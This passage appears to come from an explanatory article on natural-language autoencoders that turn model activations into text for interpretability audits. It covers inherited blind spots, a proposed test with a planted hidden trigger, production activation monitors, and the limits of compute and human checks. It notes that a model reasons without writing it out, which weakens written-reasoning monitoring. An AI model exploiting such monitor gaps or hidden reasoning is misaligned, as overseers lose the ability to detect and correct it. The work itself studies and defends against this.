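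Blind spots could also come from the summaries that Opus 4.5 wrote for the first stage of training. The prompt suggested kinds of features to look for, such as genre, syntax and logical structure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

Researchers could look for inherited blind spots by swapping the describer, as in the explainer experiments. The team found that an NLA trained for one version of a model usually works on its finetuned versions too. Researchers could add a hidden trigger to a model, then read its activations with two NLAs, one initialized as a copy of the altered model and the other as a copy of the original. If only the second NLA's descriptions mentioned the trigger, the first probably missed it because it was copied from the altered model. If neither NLA's descriptions mentioned it, the problem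 could be the method or the choice of layer.

### Monitoring and human checks

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and toward work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith, Neel Nanda and six others describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

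Monitoring activations directly is becoming more important, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

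Compute also limits audits that use NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which transcripts, and which parts of them, to examine. In the case of the unexpected Russian, the researchers knew where to look because the answer was strange.

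The team also trained activation oracles, which answer specific questions about an activation, and found that rewording a question could change their scores by 10%. A leading question can also prompt a plausible guess. NLAs avoid this problem because they describe an activation without being asked a question, but a person or another model still has to decide which parts of the description matter.

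People then check samples of the output. The published checks are small, covering 186 descriptions for the awareness grader and 22 reports for the auditing grader, and the tool's developers did both. Checks by independent raters would be stronger, especially if the raters also examined descriptions that the grader had not flagged.

Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. For the language problem, it could search the training data, and for the arithmetic problem, it could trace SAE features. These checks take more work than reading a description, so the researchers use NLAs mainly to decide which hypotheses to test.
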